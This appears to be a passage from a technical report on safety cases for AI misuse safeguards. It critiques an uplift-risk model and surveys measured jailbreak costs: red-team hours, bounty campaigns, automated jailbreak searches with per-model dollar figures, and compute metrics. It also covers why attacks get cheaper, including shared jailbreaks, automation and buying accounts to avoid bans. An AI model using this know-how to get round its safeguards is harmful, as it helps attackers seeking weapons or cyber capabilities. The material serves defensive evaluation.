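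| *R*(*A*), *U*(*A*ₚₒₛₜ) | Expected harm per year in a scenario; the harm the guarded assistant adds | Outputs |
| *a* | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts |
| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts |
| *T*, *f*(*t*) | The time an attacker will invest, and its probability density | Experts |
| *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) | Probability that an attempt succeeds, given *t* of work and no assistant | Experts |
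| *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*) | The same with the unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) | The same with the guarded assistant | Equation 4 |
| *r* | Number of harmful requests made so far | Variable |
| *Q* | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time to the unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time spent on evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered, a random variable with its own density | Red team |

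The paper also uses a bold T for the risk limit, which has nothing to do with the time *T*.

Equation 1 defines uplift as the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant:

*U*(*A*ₚₒₛₜ) = *R*(*A*ₚₒₛₜ) − *R*(*A*ₙₒₙₑ)  (1)

Equations 2 and 3 calculate those two risks in the same way. For each length of time an attacker might invest, the analyst multiplies the chance of success by how common that length of time is. Adding up over all lengths gives the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying by the number of attempts and the damage per success then gives the expected harm:

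*R*(*A*ₙₒₙₑ) = *aD* ∫₀^∞ *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*  (2, corrected)

*R*(*A*ₚₒₛₜ) = *aD* ∫₀^∞ *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*  (3)

In the May 2025 version, equation 2 has *p*ₚᵣₑ where this report has *p*ₙₒₙₑ. This must be a misprint, because the paper defines *p*ₙₒₙₑ but never uses it, and its summary describes the existing risk as the risk without the assistant. The printed right-hand side is the correct formula for an unguarded assistant. Anyone who used it for a guarded one would subtract the risk without safeguards from the risk with them. Since safeguards in this model can only slow attackers down, the result would never be above zero, and every guarded assistant would pass.

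Equation 4 brings in the red team's result:

*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)  (4)

A novice using the assistant without safeguards needs time *r*/*Q* to make *r* requests. With safeguards, the novice also spends time *E*(*r*) on evasion, and so reaches the same chance of success that much later. For example, if 60 requests take 20 days without safeguards and evasion takes 60 days in total, the novice needs 80 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have reached in 20.

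### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 attempts a year. The time an attacker persists follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the chance of lasting at least *x* days is e^(−*x*/30). An attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 if the attacker persists for at least 120 days without the assistant, or at least 20 + *E* days with it, where *E* is the number of days spent on evasion. Anyone who gives up earlier fails. To keep the arithmetic simple, the 100 attempts include people who stop within two weeks, whom Clymer and colleagues would leave out.

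If *D* is one success, so that the model counts successes instead of damage, the integrals reduce to

successes per year without the assistant = 100 × 0.1 × e^(−120/30) = 0.18

successes per year with it = 100 × 0.1 × e^(−(20 + *E*)/30)

| Days of evasion, *E* | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

At *E* = 100, evasion takes exactly as much time as the assistant saves. Clymer and colleagues mention that experts may not need the full calculation if jailbreaking generally takes longer than the time it saves. Above 100 days, equation 4 gives fewer successes than there would be with no assistant. Real attackers would ignore an assistant that slowed them down, so an analyst should set the uplift to zero in that range.

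Between those extremes, each additional 21 days of evasion halves the expected number of successes. If the risk limit allows an expected 0.5 extra successes per year, the threshold is about 60 days.

Since *E* is a random variable, the analyst has to average the *successes* over its possible values rather than calculate them from the average number of days. Suppose evasion takes 10 days for half of the attackers and 110 for the others. Using the mean of 60 days gives 0.70 successes, but the correct figure is 1.9, because the fast attackers raise the expected number of successes far more than the slow ones lower it. A red team report that gives only the average time can therefore make a safeguard look much better than it is.

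### Which way the assumptions err

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. As written, most of them understate it.

1. *No novice succeeds in less than the two weeks that define an attempt.* If some do, the model leaves them out and understates the risk. The faster the assistant makes the work, the harder this is to defend. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case is difficult to justify where a few requests are enough to do significant harm.

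2. *The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are evenly spread over time.* An assistant with a reputation for being useful may attract more of them, so this also understates the risk. If its release doubled the attempts to 200 in the worked example, with *E* = 60, there would be 1.4 successes a year, and the uplift would be 1.2 instead of 0.51. Entering 200 for *a* is not a complete remedy. Equation 2 would then double the baseline as well, and the uplift would come out as 1.0.

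3. *Each attempt is independent.* This makes no difference to the expected number of successes by itself, because expectations add up whether or not the attempts are linked. It does understate the chance of a very bad year in which several succeed together. If attackers learn from each other's successes, the expected number is too low as well.

4. *The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.* The estimate is too low if the assistant also saves money, or makes a successful attack more damaging. The equations have one value of *D* for a world with the assistant and a world without it. (Society can reduce *D* or the chance of success too, for example by hardening critical infrastructure, and the model can take account of that if experts estimate the effect.)

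5. *Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.* A well-informed attacker would put only the most valuable questions to the guarded assistant and look up the rest elsewhere, losing less time than equation 4 predicts. The risk is again too low. The red team's rules partly compensate for this, because testers may start with whichever requests are easiest to get answered, while a real attacker has to follow the order of the project.

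6. *Novices aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more.* Clymer and colleagues recommend using an upper bound for this number, as the conservative choice. That is right for the red team test, where the developer repairs weaknesses after a set number of successful requests, so a higher number gives the testers more answers between repairs. In equation 4, a higher number does the opposite.

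For example, suppose the work takes 20 days with an unguarded assistant, and each request takes one day of evasion. At *Q* = 3 requests a day, the attacker makes 60 requests and spends 60 days on evasion, and the model predicts 0.70 successes a year. At *Q* = 1, the attacker makes 20 requests and spends 20 days on evasion, and the model predicts 2.6 successes a year. The upper bound on *Q* gives the *lower* risk because, in the model, a higher *Q* means that the project needs more answers. A careful developer would use a high figure in the test and a low one in the equation, or at least try both. With a universal jailbreak, the two risk estimates are nearly the same, since further requests take almost no effort once the attacker has it.

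Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally better than no model. They also worry that evaluations with too many pessimistic choices would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. Both points are fair, but the list above suggests that the greater danger is that this model is too optimistic. It is conservative only if experts choose parameters pessimistic enough to outweigh its optimistic assumptions, and the safety case should show by how much they do.

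### Why a single threshold is a simplification

The numbered form of the argument requires only the most that any attacker will spend, while the uplift model requires the whole distribution of what attackers will spend. The next table compares three populations of 100 attackers with the same average patience of 30 days. Everything else is as before.

| | Exponential | All last exactly 30 days | 95 last 10 days, 5 last 410 days |
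|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.18 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *E* = 100 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *E* = 60 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *E* = 10 | 3.7 | 10 | 0.5 |
| *E* = 0 | 5.1 | 10 | 0.5 |

Only the middle population has a true threshold: everyone can finish the project if evasion takes up to 10 days, and nobody can if it takes longer. In the population on the right, the safeguard doesn't change the expected number of successes, because the impatient attackers give up even without it and the patient ones would succeed even without the assistant. With exponential patience, the risk falls gradually, and some attackers will exceed any threshold the developer picks.

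A threshold is still useful because an owner can monitor one number more easily than a curve, but it should be derived from the distribution and the risk limit. If an author just asserts that "no novice would spend more than two months", a reviewer should ask how many would spend one month and how many would spend three.

The distribution is the input with the least evidence behind it. A developer can pay a red team to measure evasion, but it can't survey people planning large-scale harm about their patience, so experts have to guess. The result is very sensitive to their guesses. At *E* = 60, the uplift in the worked example is 0.51 with a mean patience of 30 days. It falls to 0.04 if the mean is 15 days and rises to 1.3 if the mean is 60 days. An error of a factor of two in either direction matters as much as a serious mistake in the red team's measurement. A developer should report the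 uplift for several plausible distributions, including one with a few extremely persistent people.

### The threshold moves with the model

Even a well-chosen threshold applies only to the model it was set for, because people will put more effort into reaching a more useful tool. Common Criteria says more generally that a more valuable asset is more likely to motivate an attack, and that a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the expertise and resources to carry it out. It also says that an asset's value is subjective and that one can rarely derive a probability of attack from motivation.

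The effect is easiest to calculate for an attacker who wants money. Suppose a successful attack would bring in $60,000, and the model raises the chance of success from 10% to 20%. Access to the model is then worth up to $6,000, the figure in the register entry. If an upgraded model raises the chance to 30%, access is worth up to $12,000, which is above the $10,000 threshold. The classifiers still cost $15,000 to get past, so the attack doesn't pay yet. But premise 3, that no relevant attacker will spend as much as the threshold, is now false. The developer can repair the argument by raising the threshold to, say, $13,000, but this reduces the margin from 1.5 to about 1.15. The effect can't be calculated this way for an attacker who wants revenge or notoriety, though that person may well persist for longer too.

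In the uplift model, a better assistant shortens the project. If the project takes 5 days instead of 20 once the attacker has evaded the safeguards, evasion has to take 75 days instead of 60 to keep the expected number of successes at 0.70. A better assistant can also make attackers more patient, but the model leaves this out because it applies the same *f*(*t*) in every scenario. An analyst can add this effect by giving attackers who have access to the assistant their own patience distribution. Suppose the upgrade leaves the project at 20 days but convinces attackers, rightly or wrongly, that they are more likely to succeed, and their mean patience rises from 30 to 45 days. Evasion then has to take 100 days to keep the expected number of successes at 0.70.

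A developer that puts a stronger model behind an existing safeguard therefore needs a new threshold, even if a new red team takes as long to break the safeguard as the last one did. The register entry should name the model version it applies to and expire when that version changes.

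## Measuring what an attack costs today

A threshold is useful only when compared with an estimate of what the attack costs now. In the example register entry, that estimate is $15,000, because the red team's cheapest success took 100 hours. Evaluators have no agreed unit for such estimates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale that grades how easy a jailbreak is to discover from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, but those grades can't be compared with a threshold in dollars or days. Published tests report expert hours, the results of paid red-teaming, dollars spent on queries, or computation. The figures differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

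### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares tests for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took over 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. At the register's wage of $150 an hour, the cost rose from $25 to just over $1,050.

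That increase doesn't extend to every system or every type of request. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, gave further timings in *State of Jailbreaks*. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Among recent models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. More capable models aren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the progress to companies' investment in safeguards.

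Newer figures are of the same order. In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. A configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final one. The security vendor Penligent reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning they knew or could see more about the system than a customer would.

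Davies calls his team's hours "a pretty rough metric". The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes the team attacking a chatbot with a program it had written, which sent thousands of prompts automatically. The hours don't include writing that program, the computation it uses or the team's years of practice. Someone starting from nothing might need weeks to do what the institute does in an afternoon. The published figures also give only one time per system, so a reader can't tell how much a second team's time would have differed.

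### Paid red-teaming

A developer can also pay many outsiders to attack a system and count what they find. Anthropic has done this repeatedly with Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues introduced the classifiers in 2025 and tested them over thousands of hours of red-teaming. Their system needed 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which made it awkward to deploy.

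Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* on campaigns against four versions, including their own implementation of the older design. Each campaign gave testers eight harmful questions and offered payouts that grew with the number answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that an unguarded model would give. An attack was a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions. The second-to-last column counts attacks that got answers to all eight.

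| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | All eight questions | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
| Answers checked together with questions | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the one |
| Cheap first check, expensive second | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the five |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the one |

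The number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries fell from 0.019 for the older design to 0.005 for the production version. That looks like a large improvement, but the second figure depends on a single find. If the production version had been no better than the older design, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 finds on average, and luck alone would have produced one or none about 12% of the time. The absence of an attack that answered all eight questions is weaker evidence still. At the older rate, testers would have found 1.1 of these on average, and none at all about a third of the time. (These calculations treat queries as independent. They aren't, since a tester sends many variations of one idea, so the real evidence is weaker than the query counts suggest.)

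The cost estimate also depends on whose hours are counted. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, and the one who found the high-risk vulnerability reported 30. At $150 an hour, finding it cost either $260,400 or $4,500. Attackers don't know in advance whether they will be lucky, so the larger figure is the better estimate of what a single attacker should expect to spend. But the successful tester spent only $4,500 worth of time and could have passed the method on to others. A red team report should give both figures and the number of testers.

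A tester with a one-in-ten chance of winning a $35,000 bounty has reason to spend at most $3,500 on the attempt, so an unclaimed bounty doesn't show that the attack costs more than the bounty pays.

### Dollars spent on searching

The *AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures the cost of an automated search for jailbreaks. In July 2026, its researchers took 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random candidates. Experts assembled another 500. The researchers ran all 1,500 against four models, using requests from five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

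Each candidate was first tested on eight requests per field. If it succeeded on at least half of a field's requests, it was tested on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, it was tested on the full set of 72. A candidate counted as universal in a field if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The experts' candidates did far better, with 385 out of 500 succeeding on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither search found any universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

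Dividing the money spent by the number of finds is a crude estimate. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be minor variations on the same idea. FAR.AI therefore also models an attacker who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first one that proves reliable:

expected cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-copies

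The attacker tests each candidate with eight queries and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Each remaining candidate is tested up to a total of 103 queries, enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one with reasonable confidence. FAR.AI compares this attacker with one who uses all 103 queries on every candidate.

| Model and field | Attacker who screens first | Attacker who tests everything fully |
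|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, four fields | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, four fields | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Both models, biology | None found | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all fields | None found | None found |

Getting past Grok's safeguards cost $58, $102 or $954, depending on the field and on how sensibly the attacker spent money. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. FAR.AI says the amounts assume an attacker with its tools and are not an absolute price for anyone else. They also leave out labour, and half an hour of work at $150 an hour would more than double the $58.

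A safety case about biological misuse could not use the $58 figure, because the random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the models. However, FAR.AI used an automated judge, and when people checked its verdicts, they found that it had missed 20 of 60 successful biology answers. If it misses a third of all successes, a jailbreak that works every time will score about 67% and fail the 75% test, so some universal biology jailbreaks for Grok or Gemini may have gone uncounted. The judge's errors are less likely to explain why the search found none for Claude and GPT, because people who checked 100 answers from an earlier version of each found no successful ones.

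### What a search without success proves

Suppose a red team tries *n* candidate attacks, each with the same independent chance *p* of working, and all of them fail. This happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The red team can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would make *n* failures less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

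An attacker needs 1/*p* tries on average, which is then at least *n*/3. If each try costs *k*,

expected attack cost ≥ *nk*/3.

The red team spent *nk*, so a failed search supports an expected attack cost of only a third of the search's budget. To support a threshold of $10,000 this way, a developer has to spend $30,000 and find no working attack.

The same reasoning works for hours, if each hour of work has the same chance of success. The testers of Anthropic's production version found no attack that answered all eight questions in 1,736 hours, which supports an estimate that testers like them would need at least 580 hours on average, or about $87,000. The reasoning also applies to a search that ends in one success, because the search had found nothing until then. In the example register entry, if the red team's 100 hours were its whole search, the best estimate of the cost is $15,000, but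 the lower bound is 33 hours, or $5,000, which is below the $10,000 threshold. A margin of 1.5 is too small for an estimate based on one success; it would have to be about 3.

Even then, the bound is on the average cost, and some attackers will succeed for less. If every try has the same chance of success, about one attacker in ten will succeed after spending a tenth of the average or less. To show with 95% confidence that at most one attacker in ten would succeed for $10,000 or less, the red team would have to spend about $285,000 without success.

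The bound also holds only for the kind of attack the red team tried. A thousand failures in a random search show that no more than 0.3% of candidates from that pool work, but attackers who choose their candidates well may succeed more often. In FAR.AI's tests, the experts' candidates were universal 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. The bound doesn't cover methods outside the pool either, and FAR.AI deliberately left out those that adapt to a model's responses. Near-copies among the candidates weaken the bound further, because testing a thousand versions of one bad idea is hardly more informative than testing one.

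FAR.AI's lower bound uses the same rule. Its formula divides the number of candidates by the number expected to pass, which doesn't work when none pass. FAR.AI then divides by −ln(0.05), or about 3, instead, so the attacker has to try *n*/3 candidates. This gives the $14,200 that FAR.AI reports for all the results marked "none found" in the table.

It is strange that all these results have the same $14,200 figure, because the bound in the formula depends on each model's price per query and on how many queries a candidate gets. An attacker who screens candidates first spends eight queries on a hopeless one instead of 103. If $14,200 is right for an attacker who tests every candidate fully, the formula as printed gives about $1,100 for one who screens, on a model where almost no candidate passes the screen. FAR.AI may have applied one common ceiling to all these results. A safety case with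 a $10,000 threshold shouldn't rely on the $14,200 unless it has been recalculated for the model in question. FAR.AI also writes that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much, but the calculation bounds only the average.

### Computation

Computation is a more stable unit than dollars or hours. Cryptographers have long described the strength of a system by its work factor, the computational effort needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) applies this idea to language models by estimating the arithmetic operations in each step of an attack, mainly from the sizes of the models involved and the length of the text.

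For an attack that may make up to *λ* queries per request, let *R*(*λ*) be the share of harmful requests on which it succeeds, and *C*(*λ*) the average computation it uses per request. Plotting *R* against *C* as *λ* increases gives a "risk-compute curve". The computation needed to reach 50% risk is the first point at which the curve gets that high:

*C*@0.5 = min { *C*(*λ*) : *R*(*λ*) ≥ 0.5 }

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten small models with three types of attack, allowing up to ten queries per request. The table compares a model with four billion weights to a version of it with extra safety training. The unit is a trillion operations, and the percentages are success rates after ten queries.

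| Model | Attack using the model's internals | Attack rewritten by another model | Attack from fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50% not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The extra training made two of the attacks more expensive and the other cheaper. An attacker who can choose will use the cheapest, and its cost rose by only 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5. A developer who reported just the middle column would claim an improvement of 43%. Averaging over requests also hides weak spots, since the cost varied up to fivefold between categories of harm within a single model.

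These costs are negligible in absolute terms. A rented processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second would run the most expensive template attack in the table in a quarter of a second, for well under a cent. The method matters more than the numbers, but it has limits. A large model uses more computation for every answer, so attacking it takes more computation even if the model is no more resistant. Customers of a hosted model pay the provider's price, however much computation their requests use. And *C*@0.5 measures the computation needed to succeed on half of a set of separate requests, not the computation needed for one technique that works on nearly all of them.

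Public figures on computation for frontier models mostly describe what developers spend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that automatic searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed dollar an hour, that is over $700,000. To estimate the cost of an attack from this figure, a reviewer would also need to know how many jailbreaks the searches found and how early they found the first. If they found one in the first thousand hours, the rest of the spending is not evidence that attacks are expensive.

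### Why measured costs come out too high

Some tests use attacks that aren't adapted to the defence. A developer may collect known jailbreaks, train a classifier to block them and then report that hardly any get through. Ehghaghi and colleagues recount that Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that adapted attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, though the original reports had claimed that attacks almost never succeeded. This is another reason to give testers full knowledge of the safeguard and time to change their approach.

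Red teams are also much smaller than the public. In the production campaign, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 1,736 hours. If 10,000 curious users each spent three hours trying after release, and were a tenth as productive as the testers, together they would find 1.7 such vulnerabilities on average. They would find more if some of them were more skilled. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

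Attackers may also keep their best methods to themselves. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that some people who discover a jailbreak hoard it. A 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, uses a toy model to explain why this can be rational. An attacker who uses a jailbreak now risks having it discovered and patched, and will gain more from misusing a model released next year than one available today.

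Let Δ be the number of months the attacker waits. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, so it is 2^(−Δ/*h*). The model's capability doubles every *τ* months, and each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today, so the value of using it is 1 + Δ/*τ*. The expected value of waiting is the product:

*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

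Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*

or no delay if this is negative. The essay takes *τ* = 4.3 months from the research organisation METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. If the jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, the best delay is 17.3 − 4.3, or about 13 months. By then the jailbreak has a 47% chance of still working and would be worth four times as much, so waiting multiplies its expected value by 1.9. With a half-life of less than three months, the attacker should use it at once.

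The essay's two main stated assumptions are that attackers plan strategically and that defenders strengthen their safeguards when they discover new attacks. The model also assumes a steady rate of decay and a single decision about when to use the jailbreak. The result is most sensitive to the assumption that value grows by equal steps. If value doubled along with capability, an attacker with these numbers would always gain by waiting longer. If value stopped growing after the first doubling, the best delay would be 4.3 months. The direction of the effect is believable, but the 13-month delay depends too much on this assumption to be a forecast. Under the original assumptions, a jailbreak worth $10,000 today would be worth an expected $19,000 to a patient attacker, so a $15,000 bounty wouldn't persuade them to disclose it.

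### Why they can come out too low

Other features of these tests make attacks look easier than they would be for a real attacker. Safety cases are often about novices, while the testers are experts. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than the 7 hours its expert needed to develop a similar jailbreak. The institute's grey-box access also saves time, as do the free queries, sample questions and marking schemes that Anthropic gave its testers. These differences hardly matter for a novice who copies somebody else's method.

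Testers also often keep their accounts after behaviour that would get a customer banned. At the average rate in Anthropic's production campaign, 30 hours of work means about 3,400 attempts. If a customer's account were banned after 500 attempts, an attacker would need seven accounts. If each account took half an hour to set up, the seven would add three and a half hours to the 30. If identity checks raised that to two days each, they would add two weeks.

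Finally, a jailbroken model's answers may not be useful. The institute warns that its measure of compliance doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Some jailbreaks do make answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who needs reliable answers would have to keep searching past the point where the red team stopped timing. But a safety case shouldn't depend on this loss of accuracy. The institute's own universal jailbreaks extracted information about as accurate as an unguarded model's, and the *AI Security Leaderboard* cites recent research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

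## Why attacks become cheaper

A red team measures what an attack costs with the tools, prices and knowledge available at the time. Afterwards, attackers copy each other's methods, automate the search for attacks, get help from better AI models and find other routes to the same capability. The number of attackers also grows. These changes affect different premises of the numbered argument: that causing the harm requires defeating the safeguard (premise 1), that this costs at least *c* (premise 2), and that no relevant attacker will spend that much (premise 3).

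### One person pays and the others copy

Suppose finding a universal jailbreak costs $100,000, ten times the $10,000 threshold in the example register entry. The finder sells it to 1,000 people and wants only to break even, so each buyer pays $100. If finding the attack costs *F*, *n* people use it, and each of them spends *m* on applying it, then

cost per user = *F*/*n* + *m*.

Premise 2 is now wrong by a factor of about a hundred. If *m* is negligible, even 11 people can share the cost for less than $10,000 each, so a margin of ten protects the case against at most ten people who pool their money. A finder who publishes the jailbreak out of vanity doesn't need to recover any of the cost, so everyone else pays only *m*.

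The two biology tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) give some idea of how small *m* can be. Experts spent 10 minutes on the attack that used a publicly known weakness and over 7 hours on the one that needed a new jailbreak. But the two systems had different safeguards, so reuse explains only part of the gap.

Copying a public attack usually takes some work. The *AI Security Leaderboard* collected techniques from papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers, but adapted most of them before use because it expected exact copies to work less well, since providers patch attacks that circulate widely. For a novice, *m* may therefore include some skilled work.

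An attack can also carry over from one model to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attacks on one openly available model and used them on a different one, using a fraction of the compute needed to attack the second model directly. The transferred attacks succeeded on only 15% of requests, but a developer still can't assume that attackers start from nothing when it releases a new model.

### Programs that replace skilled work

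Red teams consist largely of people with scarce skills, and the register entry values their time at $150 an hour. Once someone has written a program that searches for jailbreaks, the main costs of running another search are computing and query fees.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) puts the cost of automated attacks on two production classifiers at $330 and $210, with 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively. Both amounts are far below a $10,000 threshold, but they exclude the months of research and development behind the attacks. If two people spent three months on that work full-time, their labour alone would be worth about $156,000. Like a shared jailbreak, an automated attack is therefore expensive to develop but cheap for anyone who gets a copy of the program.

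The queries were also cheap because the test accounts were exempt from bans. The attacks set off many flags, and Davies and colleagues expect that a provider would probably ban an ordinary account for this. If a provider bans each account after 500 queries, an attacker who needs 660,000 queries needs 1,320 accounts. Those accounts cost $99,000 if setting up each one takes half an hour of skilled work, but only $6,600 if someone sells them ready-made for $5 each.

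The complete attack would cost either about $99,000 or about $7,000, and the threshold is $10,000. The classifier adds almost nothing to either total, so the safety case now depends on the price of an account. A developer can raise that price by checking identities or by linking accounts that share payment details. The developer can also look for patterns across many requests, as Davies and colleagues recommend. A classifier that judges each exchange separately can't detect that the same person has already failed 10,000 times.

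Automation can also undermine premise 3 if the safety case measures attackers' patience in hours. An attacker who would give up after 60 hours of their own work may be willing to leave a program running for 600.

More computation isn't always a good substitute for skill, however. When AISI gave models more tokens (the units of text that models process) for hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, going from 20% to 60% takes eight doublings, or 256 times the budget. This is a reason to doubt that an attacker can automate the hardest intrusions by spending only a little more. Searching for a jailbreak is a different task and may not follow the same pattern.

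### Cheaper and more capable tools

An attacker's AI tools keep getting cheaper for the same quality of work. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across six benchmarks, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900, depending on the level of performance. The data cover April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 work. The fastest declines were the most recent, so they may not last.

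*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found factors of 24.5 and 3.23 on two mathematics benchmarks. Because these estimates vary so widely, a reviewer should distrust any safety case that relies on a single rate.

These are prices for a fixed result, which is what matters to an attacker with a fixed job. However, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found no clear decline in token prices for flagship models, although prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Du attributes the lack of decline to models that reason at length before answering, whose tokens cost 31.5 times as much on average.

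An attacker may pay for two models, the one that helps with the attack and the one under attack. Suppose an attack costs $15,000, made up of $9,000 for 60 hours of skilled work, $4,000 for queries to a flagship model, and $2,000 for the attacker's own AI tools. If the tools become ten times cheaper and nothing else changes, the attack still costs $13,200. If AI tools could already do the skilled work for the same $9,000, the attacker would spend $11,000 on tools, and the same price cut would reduce the total to $5,100. Falling tool prices make little difference until automation has shifted most of the cost from labor to computation.

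Attackers can also get more out of a model they already have by improving its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and divides its work into steps. AISI spent two weeks doing this for one leading model on cyber tasks. The new version reached the same 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens, so each success cost about an eighth as much. AISI measured this on a development set, a collection of tasks that researchers use for tuning, so the saving may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

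Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found even larger differences, with a model's efficiency on a benchmark sometimes varying a hundredfold between scaffolds. In their data, scaffolds explained more of the variation in price and performance than models did. A scaffold that helps one model may also hinder another. This complicates a safety case because an attacker can build a better scaffold in private, without needing a new model or a price cut, and the developer would see no public sign of it.

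Models can also complete increasingly long tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to do it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

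A separate study by the research firm Lyptus found a similar rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019.

The measurements are rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or longer. Its simulated company networks have no active defenders. As models complete longer tasks, an attacker can leave longer stretches of an intrusion to them and hire fewer people, though a doubling in task length doesn't mean that an attack costs half as much. The reduced need for people threatens premise 2 mainly in arguments that the model's weights are too expensive to steal.

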